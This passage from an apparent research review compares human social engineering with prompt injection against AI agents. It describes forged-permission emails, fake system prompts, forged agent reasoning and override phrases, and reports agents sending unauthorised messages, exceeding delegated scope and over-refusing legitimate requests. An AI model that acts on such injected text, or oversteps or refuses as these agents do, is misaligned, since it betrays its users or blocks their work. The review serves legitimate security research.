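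Grzyb and Dolinski reject the wider conclusion that orders don't matter. They argue that a subordinate can hear even a polite request from an authority as a command, which would make the first three prods orders too. They also object that the photograph task harmed no one and involved no real pressure from an authority. Participants had heard at the start that they could withdraw at any time, so the experimenter contradicted a promise when he used the fourth prod and told them they had no choice.

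If that last explanation is right, the order failed because it conflicted with something participants already knew, not because it came without a reason. An order to ignore previous instructions has a similar weakness, since it draws attention to the instructions it is meant to cancel. Some evidence also suggests that firm direction increased obedience earlier in the procedure. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and found that the experimenter's directiveness was one of eight factors that influenced whether people went to the maximum shock.

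Gibson, by contrast, argues that obedience never required explicit orders, because people also respond to the implicit demands of the system they are in. He illustrates this with a participant who completed the experiment without receiving a direct order. The laboratory, the apparatus and the supposed study of learning made continuing appear to be what his role required. This is very close to a plausibility attack in which the whole experiment is the pretext.

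### A doctor on the telephone and a queue for the copier

An order can still be very effective when the person giving it claims the right false identity. Hofling and colleagues (1966), in *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, had an unknown man telephone nurses on 22 hospital wards. He gave a doctor's name and told each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug. The label listed a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and hospital rules barred doctors from ordering drugs by telephone. Of the 22 nurses, 21 had started to give the drug, which was a placebo, before an observer stepped in.

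Which kind of attack this was depends on whether the call is judged by the hospital's written rules or by normal practice on the ward. Under the rules, the nurse should have refused even a real doctor, so the truth test makes the call a command with a false identity attached. But nurses said afterwards that doctors often gave orders this way and became annoyed if anyone objected, so by the ward's normal practice the caller had a very good pretext.

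*Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (Rank and Jacobson, 1977) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions and found much less compliance. The caller asked for an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and the nurses were free to consult other people. Only 2 of 18 got ready to give it. Because the researchers changed both the drug and the chance to consult, it is unclear which change reduced compliance. Either could have, since a nurse might recognize the overdose from knowing the usual dose or learn of it by asking a colleague.

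Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) separated the reason from the request more cleanly in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. Some heard no reason, some heard that the experimenter was in a rush, and some heard the empty reason that the experimenter had to make copies.

When the experimenter had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without a reason, 94% with the real reason and 93% with the empty one. With 20 pages, 24% agreed whether or not they heard the empty reason, and 42% agreed when they heard the real one. Each figure comes from only about 20 people, and nobody received an order. Still, the results suggest that people check whether a reason makes sense mainly when agreeing would inconvenience them. An attacker who asks for a small favour may not need a very convincing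 reason.

### How well an email fits the recipient's work

Many organisations send their staff simulated phishing emails and count how many people click. A low click rate is hard to interpret because the staff may be alert or the email may be unconvincing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale to rate how difficult each email is to recognise as phishing. Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2020) explain the method in *Categorizing Human Phishing Difficulty*.

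One part of the scale counts visible cues that something is wrong, such as spelling mistakes or a sender's address that doesn't match the name. The other part, premise alignment, measures how well the email's story fits the recipient's work. Raters give points if the email imitates a workplace process, is relevant to the recipient's job, matches current events or makes ignoring it seem risky. They subtract points if staff have recently had training or warnings about that kind of message. The emails that are hardest to detect have few cues and a premise that fits well.

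The same phishing email can therefore be hard for one department to recognize and easy for another. A fake unpaid invoice fits the work of someone who pays suppliers all day, but it may puzzle a laboratory technician. In *User Context* (2018), Greene, Steves and colleagues studied phishing exercises in a unit of about 70 people at a US government research institution. Clickers and non-clickers interpreted the same cues differently, depending on whether the email's premise matched their work. Clickers worried about failing to respond to something important, while non-clickers worried about what the link might do.

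A much larger test supports the scale as a whole. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, sent simulated phishing emails to 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company. The click rate rose from 7.0% for emails that the Phish Scale rated easy to 15.0% for those it rated hard. Training did not significantly change the click rate. But the overall rating combines visible cues with premise alignment, so the higher click rate for hard emails can't be attributed to the premise alone.

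Premise alignment resembles task fit, but it describes the attacker's story rather than the requested act. An email about a real office move can have a premise that suits its reader perfectly and still ask for a password that no office move would require.

### How people judge context

Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes how people see through a pretext. In its main example, a customer at a drive-through restaurant orders a burger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would do it. According to the essay, people have at least three kinds of defence against such requests: general instincts about what is normal and risky, norms of trust learned from dealing with others, and workplace procedures.

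People use these defences to weigh several layers of context. The perceptual layer is what they see and hear, the relational layer is who is asking, and the normative layer is what is appropriate for someone in their role. When the layers conflict, one worker might follow the restaurant's rules despite an angry customer, giving the normative layer more weight than the perceptual one. Another might break a rule because a manager said so, giving the relational layer the most weight. People also have what the essay calls an interruption reflex, which makes them stop and reconsider if something feels wrong, and they can ask their boss.

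A pretext works by falsifying one or more of these layers. To get the cash, a thief might arrive with a camera crew and claim to be filming a commercial, or dress as the bank manager who collects the takings. According to the essay, such tricks have only a slim chance of working, but a real scammer who phoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, claiming to be a police officer, convinced managers to strip-search their employees. His long calls gave him time to change a manager's idea of the situation gradually, so there may have been no single moment when the request felt abnormal.

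By contrast, the essay argues, language models reduce all these layers to similarities between pieces of text, and they tend to make a decision when a person would check with someone. It concludes that current models are far more gullible than people. That is out of date for plain orders, which frontier models now usually ignore. For pretexts, more than half of the unwarned employees at Twente gave a stranger their office key, so people compare less favorably with models than the drive-through example suggests.

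### Limits of the comparison with agents

OpenAI has compared its own agents with customer-service staff, but these experiments provide no human success rate for commands to compare with the rates for pretexts. None of them gave some people a command and others a pretext while asking both groups for the same act. The photograph study came closest, since everyone had the same task and only the prod changed, but continuing hurt nobody. Langer and colleagues kept the request the same and varied the reason, but did not include an order. The key experiment varied authority and warnings but kept the same story.

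Published cases of social engineering are mostly pretexts because attackers expect plain commands to fail. Few social engineers walk into an office and tell the staff to forget their rules, and fewer write about it. If a collection of successful attacks on people contains few commands, that shows what experienced attackers prefer, but not how often commands would succeed.

Some of the pressures that make people comply may not affect an agent. Grzyb and Dolinski discuss the idea that Milgram's participants continued partly because they dreaded confronting the experimenter in person. An average of 11.25% of participants completed the experiment in conditions where they could stop without such a confrontation, compared with 54.61% where they couldn't. An employee may be similarly reluctant to seem rude to a polite visitor. An agent reading an email doesn't face anyone in person, though its training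 to be helpful could have a comparable effect. The rates from face-to-face experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will comply.

Attackers can also retry far more easily against an agent than against a person. An employee who has just refused to install a program will probably be suspicious of a second call that afternoon, and may warn colleagues. An agent that starts each task with no memory of the last attempt will be no more suspicious of the next one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a success rate of 1%, 100 attempts give the attacker a 63% chance.

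Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overstate the danger. In the Claude Opus 4.6 results for a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, eight would have been enough to reach the success rate that the attacks reached after 200. Some of the tested situations must have been much harder to attack than others. Even so, a success rate that would be tolerable for a single telephone call can be unacceptable for an agent that strangers can attack thousands of times.

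A successful pretext is also easier to reuse on agents than on people. The callers at Twente fooled 12 of the 26 unwarned researchers, but they couldn't have known in advance which 12, because people differ in experience, mood and knowledge of their workplace. Thousands of customers may run agents built on the same model with similar instructions, so an attacker can practise on one copy and use the best wording on the others. Differences in tools and prompts will make some attempts fail, but the attacker doesn't have to develop a new pretext for each target.

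Agents have one advantage over people, which is that an operator can repeat a warning in their instructions for every task. The leaflet at Twente had apparently lost its effect within two weeks, even among employees who remembered it. Repeating the warning only guarantees that the model receives it. The model still has to recognise that a particular message is the kind the warning described, which the warned employees who gave up their keys had trouble doing.

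People can also find out more before they act. A nurse can ask the pharmacist about a dose, and an office worker can walk down the corridor to check whether IT really sent someone. Many agents can't do this unless a developer builds in call-back or approval rules, and an agent that runs unattended may have nobody to ask. In this respect an agent is more like the nurses in Hofling's original study than those in Rank and Jacobson's replication. Hofling's nurses had an unfamiliar drug, a confident caller and no easy way to check.

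## Why an agent cannot always tell a false context from a true one

Hofling's nurses couldn't tell from the telephone call alone whether the caller was a real doctor, because a real doctor could have said the same things. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an AI agent is in the same position whenever it can't check what it reads. An attacker can invent a situation in which a forbidden act would be appropriate. The agent will sometimes help an attacker if it acts on such messages and sometimes block an honest request if it refuses them.

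### The five parameters of contextual integrity

The argument starts from contextual integrity, which began as a theory of privacy. Nissenbaum (2019) argues in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that privacy depends on whether sharing personal information fits the norms of the setting, not on keeping the information secret. A patient can properly describe symptoms to a doctor, but a priest who repeats a confession to a third party breaks a norm.

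The theory's five parameters are the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may pass, such as the subject's consent or a judge's warrant. Nissenbaum insists on all five because people interpret a description in different ways when it omits one.

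Researchers have mostly used the theory to judge what agents disclose. *Capable but Careless*, for instance, describes a 2026 test of 15 computer-use agents in which agents about equally good at their tasks differed by more than 80 percentage points in leakage. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory to all acts. The table applies their version to the email assistant and the note about an approved acknowledgement.

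| Parameter | The true value | A false value that an attacker could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Sender of the request | A stranger | A colleague, or the user in an earlier message |
| Recipient | The attacker | A department that is expecting the file |
| Subject | The user, and anyone the file mentions | Only the sender's own department |
| Type of act or information | Disclosure of a file | A routine acknowledgement |
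| Transmission principle | None, since the user delegated only a summary | A standing approval |

The note supplies a false transmission principle (the approval), and its wording makes a disclosure look like a routine acknowledgement. If the approval had been real and sufficient, the same tool call would have been right. The attacker could also falsify the sender by forging an earlier message in which the user says the assistant handles such requests. The permission would then seem to come from the one person clearly entitled to give it.

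An agent can get all five parameters right and still misjudge the act. Nissenbaum allows that a flow of information can break an established norm and still be justified, once someone has weighed the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. An attacker can therefore also argue, without inventing any permission, that acting would serve the user, for example because a colleague can't finish a schedule without a reply.

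Some specialists think that AI researchers apply Nissenbaum's theory too loosely. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine earlier works on language models, including one that Bagdasarian co-wrote. They found that researchers treated "context" as the setting of a single task, and often treated a user's directives or a legal rule as a social norm. Nissenbaum uses "context" to mean a much broader area of social life, such as healthcare or education, with its own roles and purposes. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian are open to the same criticism, because they equate the transmission principle with whatever the user delegated, and a user can delegate something that the norms of a profession forbid. The criticism matters less for prompt injection than for privacy, since the harm in an injection is that the agent acts against its user's wishes. It also doesn't affect the impossibility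 argument, because the five parameters don't appear in its formal version.

### Two states of the world and one observation

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the argument informally and then prove a short theorem in an appendix. It has four premises.

1. Whether an act is appropriate depends on the true state of the world. Call the state w and the act a. Then ok(w, a) is 1 if the act is appropriate in that state and 0 if it isn't.
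2. The agent doesn't see w. It sees an observation O(w), which consists of the evidence it has verified and everything else it has read. The observation includes its memory, the conversation so far and the results of any checks.
3. The agent's policy gives, for each observation, a probability p that it will perform a. The policy can be a simple rule, a neural network or a coin toss.
4. Two states, w⁺ and w⁻, produce the same observation. The act is appropriate in w⁺ and inappropriate in w⁻, and an attacker can bring about w⁻ by changing only the inputs that attackers control.

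In the running example, w⁺ is the state in which the department approved the acknowledgement, and w⁻ is the state in which the attacker invented the approval. The message in w⁺ is the attack's legitimate twin, a genuine message that reads the same. Because O(w⁺) = O(w⁻), the assistant sends the file with the same probability p in both states. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more, and if the policy is deterministic, one of them is 100%. An assistant that carries out only 5% of such attacks must also block 95% of their legitimate twins.

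Greater intelligence doesn't help an agent tell a false context from a true one when both produce identical observations. A more capable model might notice a clue that a weaker one would miss, such as an odd date, but then the observations weren't identical. The argument therefore depends on whether such pairs of contexts exist.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) presents a different kind of impossibility theorem, about wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. If a wrapper gives similar prompts similar rewrites and leaves safe prompts unchanged, it can't make every output safe. The theorem depends on the geometry of the space of prompts and doesn't apply to systems that can reject an input. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't need to assume anything about similar prompts, and they count wrongly rejecting an input as one of the two errors.

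Attackers can also plant text that makes an agent refuse legitimate work. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) examines such attacks and reports that a caution-first approach backfired most in models that were initially robust. The same proof covers these attacks if *a* stands for refusing, since an agent that can't tell a false warning from a true one must sometimes either ignore real dangers or abandon legitimate work.

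### The cost of each error

The theorem doesn't determine which error an agent should prefer. That depends on how many of the messages are genuine and how bad each mistake is. Suppose acting on a genuine message gains 1 unit, acting on a fraudulent one loses 200, and refusing gains nothing. If a share q of the messages is genuine, acting on all of them gains q − 200(1 − q) per message on average, which is positive only if q is greater than 200/201, or about 99.5%.

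Suppose that 99 of every 100 messages are genuine. If the agent acts on all of them, it gains 99 and loses 200, a net loss of 101. Refusing them all is better, with a total of 0, but blocks 99 honest requests to stop one fraud. If 999 of every 1,000 are genuine, acting on all of them is better, with a net gain of 799, but the fraud succeeds. Acting on each message with probability p doesn't improve on the better of the two, because the average gain is p times the gain from always acting. The best value of p is therefore 0 or 1, unless always acting has an average gain of exactly zero, in which case every p gives the same result.

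The threshold falls quickly as the harm shrinks. If a mistake does only 2 units of harm, as it might when the agent just confirms that a message arrived, acting is worthwhile once two thirds of the messages are genuine. But attackers who learn that an agent acts on a certain kind of message have a reason to send more messages of that kind, which could push the share of genuine ones back below the threshold.

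### What a cheap check changes

Suppose the agent can look up the approval in a record that outsiders can't edit, and that each lookup carries a penalty of 0.05 units. The lookup result becomes part of the observation, which now differs between the honest and fraudulent states, so the theorem no longer applies to the pair. The table shows the totals for 100 messages, 99 of them genuine.

| Policy | Honest requests completed | Frauds carried out | Total gain |
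|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 99 | 1 | −101 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check, then act if the approval is real | 99 | 0 | 94 |

At this price, checking is better than acting without a check whenever more than one message in 4,000 is fraudulent. Even a check that misses one fraud in ten would leave an average total of 74. The check has to use a source the attacker doesn't control. If the agent verifies an approval by writing back to the address in the suspicious email, the attacker can confirm it, and the agent is no better able to tell a real approval from a fake one.

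Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that checks can resolve the ambiguity, such as verifying a sender's identity cryptographically, consulting the user, or comparing claims with outside records. But they argue that each method covers only some claims, while attackers can invent new contexts without limit. They conclude that a fully autonomous agent will always face a trade-off between complying too much and too little.

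That conclusion goes further than the theorem. The appendix extends the result to every verification method available to an agent, but only by assuming that each method leaves at least one act with an indistinguishable pair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that they don't prove this for every deployment, and that it depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control and which norm applies. For example, an agent that can pay only the accounts in a protected register can't be tricked by a forged email into sending money to a new account. It also can't pay into a supplier's genuine new account until someone updates the register.

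In many workplaces, an agent can tell a false context from a true one with a single query. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) uses pairs of simulated companies in which a user makes the same request, such as paying an invoice to a new recipient. The request is authorised in only one of the two companies, and the agent can find out which by querying the right record. Across 100 tasks, the best of 11 model configurations handled both versions correctly in only 59.8% of cases. Two configurations of GPT-6.2 explicitly refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of legitimate requests.

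Ambiguous evidence was seldom the reason these agents failed. In the unauthorised versions, 78.3% of violations came from opening protected records too early, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had gathered enough evidence. In a separate set of 12 tasks that restricted access to records, Zhao and Lin told agents which checks to make but not what the results would be. The success rates of all four models they tested rose to at least 97.2%, from between 30.6% and 86.1%. For tasks like these, the impossibility argument applies to an agent that hasn't yet made the checks. But Zhao and Lin assumed that the company's records were trustworthy, and an attacker who can alter the deciding record can make the two versions look identical again.

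### Emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments measure how current systems perform when they have little evidence to judge by. In the first, they ran their 4,200 pairs of emails through Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two Meta classifiers that score text for signs of prompt injection. Only one email in each pair included a claim of authority.

AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen email with a claim of authority than to a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Prompt Guard's AUROC was 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2's was 0.59, so neither could usefully separate the two kinds of email.

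The design made this outcome likely. The instructions for generating the emails banned override phrases, which such classifiers learn to spot, and required both versions to mention an assistant or an automated reply. Many of the neutral emails also say that a reply from the assistant would be fine. The classifiers had no access to the user's request, which determines whether a reply is allowed. The test therefore shows that these detectors don't cover false claims of authority, but it doesn't measure how well they catch commands.

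Next, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave the emails to Llama-3.3-70B and SecAlign-70B, both of which could send replies. SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama-3.3-70B with extra training to resist prompt injection. The table shows how often each model sent an email. A model should never send one when the user authorised only reading, and should almost always send one when the user authorised replies.

| What the user authorised | Kind of email | Llama | SecAlign |
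|---|---|---|---|
| Only reading | Neutral request | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Only reading | Claim of authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies | Neutral request | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies | Claim of authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim of authority made little difference, raising the rate of unauthorised sending by 4.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.1 for SecAlign. Without it, Llama still sent without authorisation about half the time, and SecAlign did so in most cases. These figures mostly reflect a failure to keep to a read-only task when somebody asks for a reply.

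SecAlign's results are surprising because its training works well against commands. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) took ordinary instructions with accompanying data and inserted an unrelated instruction into the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga in a request for an omelette recipe. They then trained the model to prefer answering the original instruction over the inserted one. On AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate from 14.7% to 1.9%. In another test on AgentDojo tasks, *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 18.7% to zero for plain imperative injections.

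This training teaches a model to ignore instructions in data, not to work out whether its user delegated a reply. That could explain why SecAlign did no better than Llama on the paired emails, but not why it did so much worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training was designed for a simpler threat, in which the model should never act on outside content, and so conflicted with a system prompt that sometimes permits action. But such a model should send fewer emails. The training may instead have made the model more likely to use its tools, since Chen and colleagues found that it completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 59.8% for the original Llama.

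The input format may also have contributed. SecAlign is designed to receive untrusted text in a special input role, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't specify which role carried their emails. If they used another role, the protection may not have applied fully. But the finding has some other support. On test cases that Chang and colleagues generated from their own taxonomy, attacks on SecAlign-70B succeeded 17.5% of the time, the same rate as with no defence.

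SecAlign was also worse at reporting attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked both models to summarise emails containing 4,300 injections written for LLMail-Inject, a public challenge, and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%.

### Attacks that adapt to the agent

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a frontier model when Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested it, was much harder to fool than Llama. In a sample of 150 scenarios where the user had authorised only reading, the fixed emails with a claim of authority got it to send a reply 0.67% of the time. Each of those emails described a situation that was supposed to make a reply appropriate, so plausibility alone was not enough against this model.

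They then had a second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the attacks. The attacking model received the assistant's system prompt, and a judge model scored each response and suggested changes. Each scenario had three independent runs of up to 15 emails, and the attack counted as a success if any run made the assistant send a reply. It succeeded in 145 of the 150 scenarios (96.7%).

Some of the increase comes from the number of tries, because the adaptive attacker had up to 45 chances per scenario and the fixed email had one. But the attacker's first email, sent before any feedback, succeeded in 61.4% of cases. It differed from the fixed emails in the apparent source of the permission. In the fixed emails, the sender claimed that someone had cleared the assistant to reply. The attacking model had instructions to make the permission look like the user's own words, usually in a forged earlier message.

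In one scenario, a human resources employee wrote that a colleague in compliance had cleared the assistant to confirm attendance at a training course. The assistant told its user that it had received no such instruction and would not act. When a forged reply made the same permission appear to come from the user, the assistant described it as something the user had explicitly said and sent the confirmation. It had correctly judged who was entitled to give permission, but had no way to tell who had written the quoted words.

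The emails that worked best on Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked on other models without further changes.

| Target model | Fixed emails | Emails written to fool Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | 92.6% |

Results for fixed emails vary widely, which suggests that models differ a lot in how readily they accept a stranger's account of what the user wants. But by the theorem, a model that rejects 149 of 150 false approvals would also reject true ones at the same rate if they came in the same words and the model had no further information.

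A second version of the attack targeted the agent's judgement about whether acting would be justified. The attacking model was allowed to appeal to values, such as the harm that delay would cause, but not to invent any permission, policy or earlier agreement. These attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2, but the attacking model often broke its rules and hinted that the user had agreed, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the figure as exploratory. In one run against GPT-5.2, the attacker claimed no false permission and still got the assistant to send a conference confirmation, mainly by presenting such replies in an email as what an assistant normally does. In another, the attacker ran out of arguments and invented a standing arrangement, and the assistant became more guarded.

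This difference doesn't establish that forged permission is stronger than persuasion, because the assistant's system prompt also changed between the two versions. The first prompt instructed the assistant to send without asking the user whenever it judged sending appropriate, while the second instructed it to check with the user if the matter was unclear. The option to check gives an assistant an easy way to resist persuasion, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have done better partly for that reason.

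### Overstepping without an attacker

Two further experiments involved no deception. In the first, a user allowed the agent to handle one kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague later asked for something else. The experiment used 300 such scenarios, covering email, code, project management and finance. In some runs the new request came right after the user gave permission, and in others it followed one to ten requests that the permission covered.

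The agents were more careful after seeing those ordinary requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of the out-of-scope requests without the history and 7.0% with it. The rate fell from 32.2% to 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4. All three still carried out more than 90% of the requests the user had authorised, so they hadn't just become less willing to act. The instructions for generating the scenarios were written with the opposite expectation, that a run of approved requests would lead agents to do more than the user had allowed.

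Some of the remaining errors are debatable. In one scenario, the user lets the assistant create or update tasks whenever a certain colleague asks. The colleague then asks it to mark a task as high priority, and the researchers count compliance as a violation, though many people would call the change an update. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that history may also be less helpful when an attacker has written part of it, because early messages could give the agent a false idea of what is normal.

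The second experiment used the forwarded emails that combine a delegated request with an unauthorised one. In one, a paralegal asked a lawyer's assistant to update a case's status, which it was allowed to do, and to tell an outside law firm that a contract's wording was acceptable. Across 100 such scenarios, GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised external message in 65%, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

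The permission was in the conversation, and the addresses showed which contacts were external, so identical observations can't explain these failures. One extra sentence from the user stopped two of the three models, which suggests they had read the original permission more broadly than the user meant.

### How the test conditions affect the results

Language models wrote most of the test material. A model generated the paired emails, GPT-5 wrote the scenarios with a history, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the threads with two requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the adaptive attacks. The researchers checked the history scenarios and the threads by hand. Real business email is messier, and people who receive it often know the sender. These experiments can't show whether an agent finds polished, self-contained emails easier or harder to judge than real ones.

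The assistant in the paired-email tests also had almost nothing to check the email against. It had only that one email, the user's request and a tool for sending replies. A deployed assistant with access to the whole mailbox could search the sent folder for the message the attacker quoted, and a forged message would normally not be there. The 96.7% success rate applies to an agent that cannot make that search and whose instructions discourage it from asking.

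No experiment included a true approval that the agent could learn about only from the email. When the user had authorised only reading, the researchers counted every reply as a mistake, and replies were correct only when the user had directly authorised them. The researchers therefore measured how often agents accept false permission, but not how many honest requests an agent would block if it rejected every approval claimed only in an email. Measuring both errors would require mixing genuine approvals with forged ones and, in some runs, letting the agent check which were genuine.

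## What happens when agents face both kinds of attack

Adaptive emails with forged permission fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 in nearly every scenario, but that experiment did not test plain orders asking for the same thing. Other researchers have tried several forms of attack on the same agents, with conflicting results. In one study of GPT-5, plausible documents worked while override commands mostly failed. In several other studies, commands worked about as well as plausible stories, or better.

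### Overrides on a small model, paperwork on GPT-5

Hofer and colleagues used the same automated search against two very different models. They took five user tasks and four malicious tasks from each of AgentDojo's four settings, which made 80 pairs, and had GPT-5 write the injections. Each search started with three candidate injections and ran for up to five rounds. GPT-5 wrote three variations of every candidate that the search kept, up to a limit of eight at a time. Its list of strategies included both false authority and social engineering, so it could write either kind of attack.

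Injections written for a single pair of tasks succeeded 44.6% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Reusable injections, whose wording could surround any malicious request, succeeded against it 45.2% of the time. The rates against GPT-5 were 4.5% and 4.7%.

The successful injections also differed between models. On Qwen3-4B, a generic order that claimed higher authority often worked on the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders, and the injections that worked on it were disguised as expected documents or required steps. In one case, GPT-5 read a forged bill and responded that the account number didn't look standard, with a request for confirmation, but its plan still used the attacker's details. In many failed attacks, GPT-5 responded with a clarifying question for the user, even when the injection included an instruction not to.

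This is the most direct evidence that plausibility attacks work on a strong model where commands don't, but it comes from reading the successful injections, not from a controlled count. Hofer and colleagues don't report how many attacks of each kind were attempted or how many succeeded. If the attacking model stopped trying overrides after a few early failures, plausible documents would make up most of the successes partly because it tried more of them.

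Overrides were enough against the small model, Qwen3-4B, but plausible forged documents might have worked just as well. The search stopped once it had an injection that seemed to work, so when an override succeeded immediately, the attacking model did not go on to try a forged document.

The reusable injections give some indirect evidence about how closely an attack must fit its task. Their wording couldn't imitate a particular bill, yet they succeeded on GPT-5 about as often as the tailored injections, and they worked at least once on 30% of the pairs, compared with about 14% for the tailored ones. An attack on GPT-5 therefore doesn't have to match the exact task. But the researchers developed the reusable wording on office, banking and Slack tasks, and its success rate on GPT-5 fell to zero on the travel tasks they had held back. On Qwen3-4B, the rate fell very little. This would make sense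 if a generic claim of authority works in any setting on a weak model, but an attack on a stronger model has to suit the setting.

### The same order in different wrapping

Ye and colleagues took one command, to upload a file of secrets, and wrote 212 templates that changed only the text around it. Some templates stated that the command came from the user, others imitated the chat markers of a different model, and the rest varied the layout, separators and claimed source. They placed the command and its surrounding text in a randomly chosen web page that the agent had to summarise.

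The researchers ranked templates by how strongly the model represented the command as user text, a measure of confusion that strongly predicted whether an attack succeeded. Templates that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5%. All of these attacks are commands under the truth test, so some commands work far better than others, and a study that tests only one weak override will underestimate the whole class.

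Imitating the agent's own reasoning worked even better. Ye and colleagues followed a hidden command with forged reasoning in which the agent seemed to conclude that it should comply. This raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model they tested, including those that had almost never obeyed the command alone.

In a separate test, a user asked a chat model for dangerous content, with forged reasoning that gave either an absurd or a sensible reason to comply. Absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, and sensible ones 63%. But when another model rewrote the passages to keep the argument and remove the style of machine reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%. Imitating that style therefore mattered far more than the quality of the reason. This result doesn't show that absurd forged invoices would also fool an agent, because an invoice doesn't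 imitate the agent's thoughts.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) came closer to a fair comparison of wordings. In each of its 20 scenarios, the malicious action and its target, such as an email address, stayed the same, and only the wording changed. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Wording | Successes out of 20 | Rate |
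|---|---|---|
| Bare order | 5 | 25% |
| Order presented as helping to complete the user's request | 11 | 55% |
| Order that claims authority or urgency | 12 | 60% |
| Order that puts the agent into an invented mode | 15 | 75% |

The wording in the second row is the closest to a plausibility attack, because it claims that other parties need the information. It did slightly worse than the claim of authority and clearly no better than the invented mode, both of which are commands. Rashidi compared each wording only with the claim of authority and found no significant difference. But comparing the invented mode directly with the bare order, using the same test, gives a p-value of about 0.004. So the wording probably did matter on this model, though the study was too small to rank the three more elaborate versions.

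These results may not apply to stronger models. Rashidi also tried the claims of authority on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of them worked. In 9 of the 20 trials, the agent answered without calling any tool, so it never read the attack. In the other 11, it called at least one tool but didn't carry out the malicious action.

### What human attackers achieved

The public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues gives a much larger sample. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. They could see the whole conversation before the attack, knew which action they had to trigger, and could try again as often as they liked. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its reply.

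Participants succeeded in 8,648 attacks, about 3.2% of their attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, at least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools directly (4.8%) and least often against coding agents (2.5%). Coding agents may have been harder to attack because their scenarios, which used transcripts from real coding tools, looked more like the models' safety training.

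Dziemian and colleagues then used language models to label the strategies in each attempt. Their final list has 27 strategies. The table shows nine of them, each with the kind of attack it is closest to under the truth test.

| Strategy | Closest kind | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the agent's reasoning | Command with a false identity | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Fake error with a recovery step | Plausibility | 14,279 | 3.7% |
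| Fake system prompt | Command with a false identity | 81,879 | 3.6% |
| Claimed justification for the act | Mostly plausibility | 138,511 | 3.5% |
| Explicit override of the rules | Command | 50,086 | 3.4% |
| Malicious text in legitimate-looking content | Either | 103,305 | 3.4% |
| New identity for the agent | Command | 13,783 | 3.3% |
| Act presented as a necessary step | Mostly plausibility | 41,416 | 3.1% |
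| Emotional appeal | Either | 1,152 | 1.6% |

Explicit overrides succeeded as often as attacks hidden in legitimate-looking content, and slightly more often than claims that the act was a necessary step. This goes against the idea that plausibility attacks generally work better. It isn't strong evidence that the two kinds work equally well, though, because each attempt has about four labels on average. A single attempt might include an override, a justification and a fake system prompt, and its result would count towards all three rates, which pulls the rates together.

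The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and people could choose which models to attack. A strategy's success rate could therefore be higher because skilled participants preferred it or because participants used it mainly on weak models.

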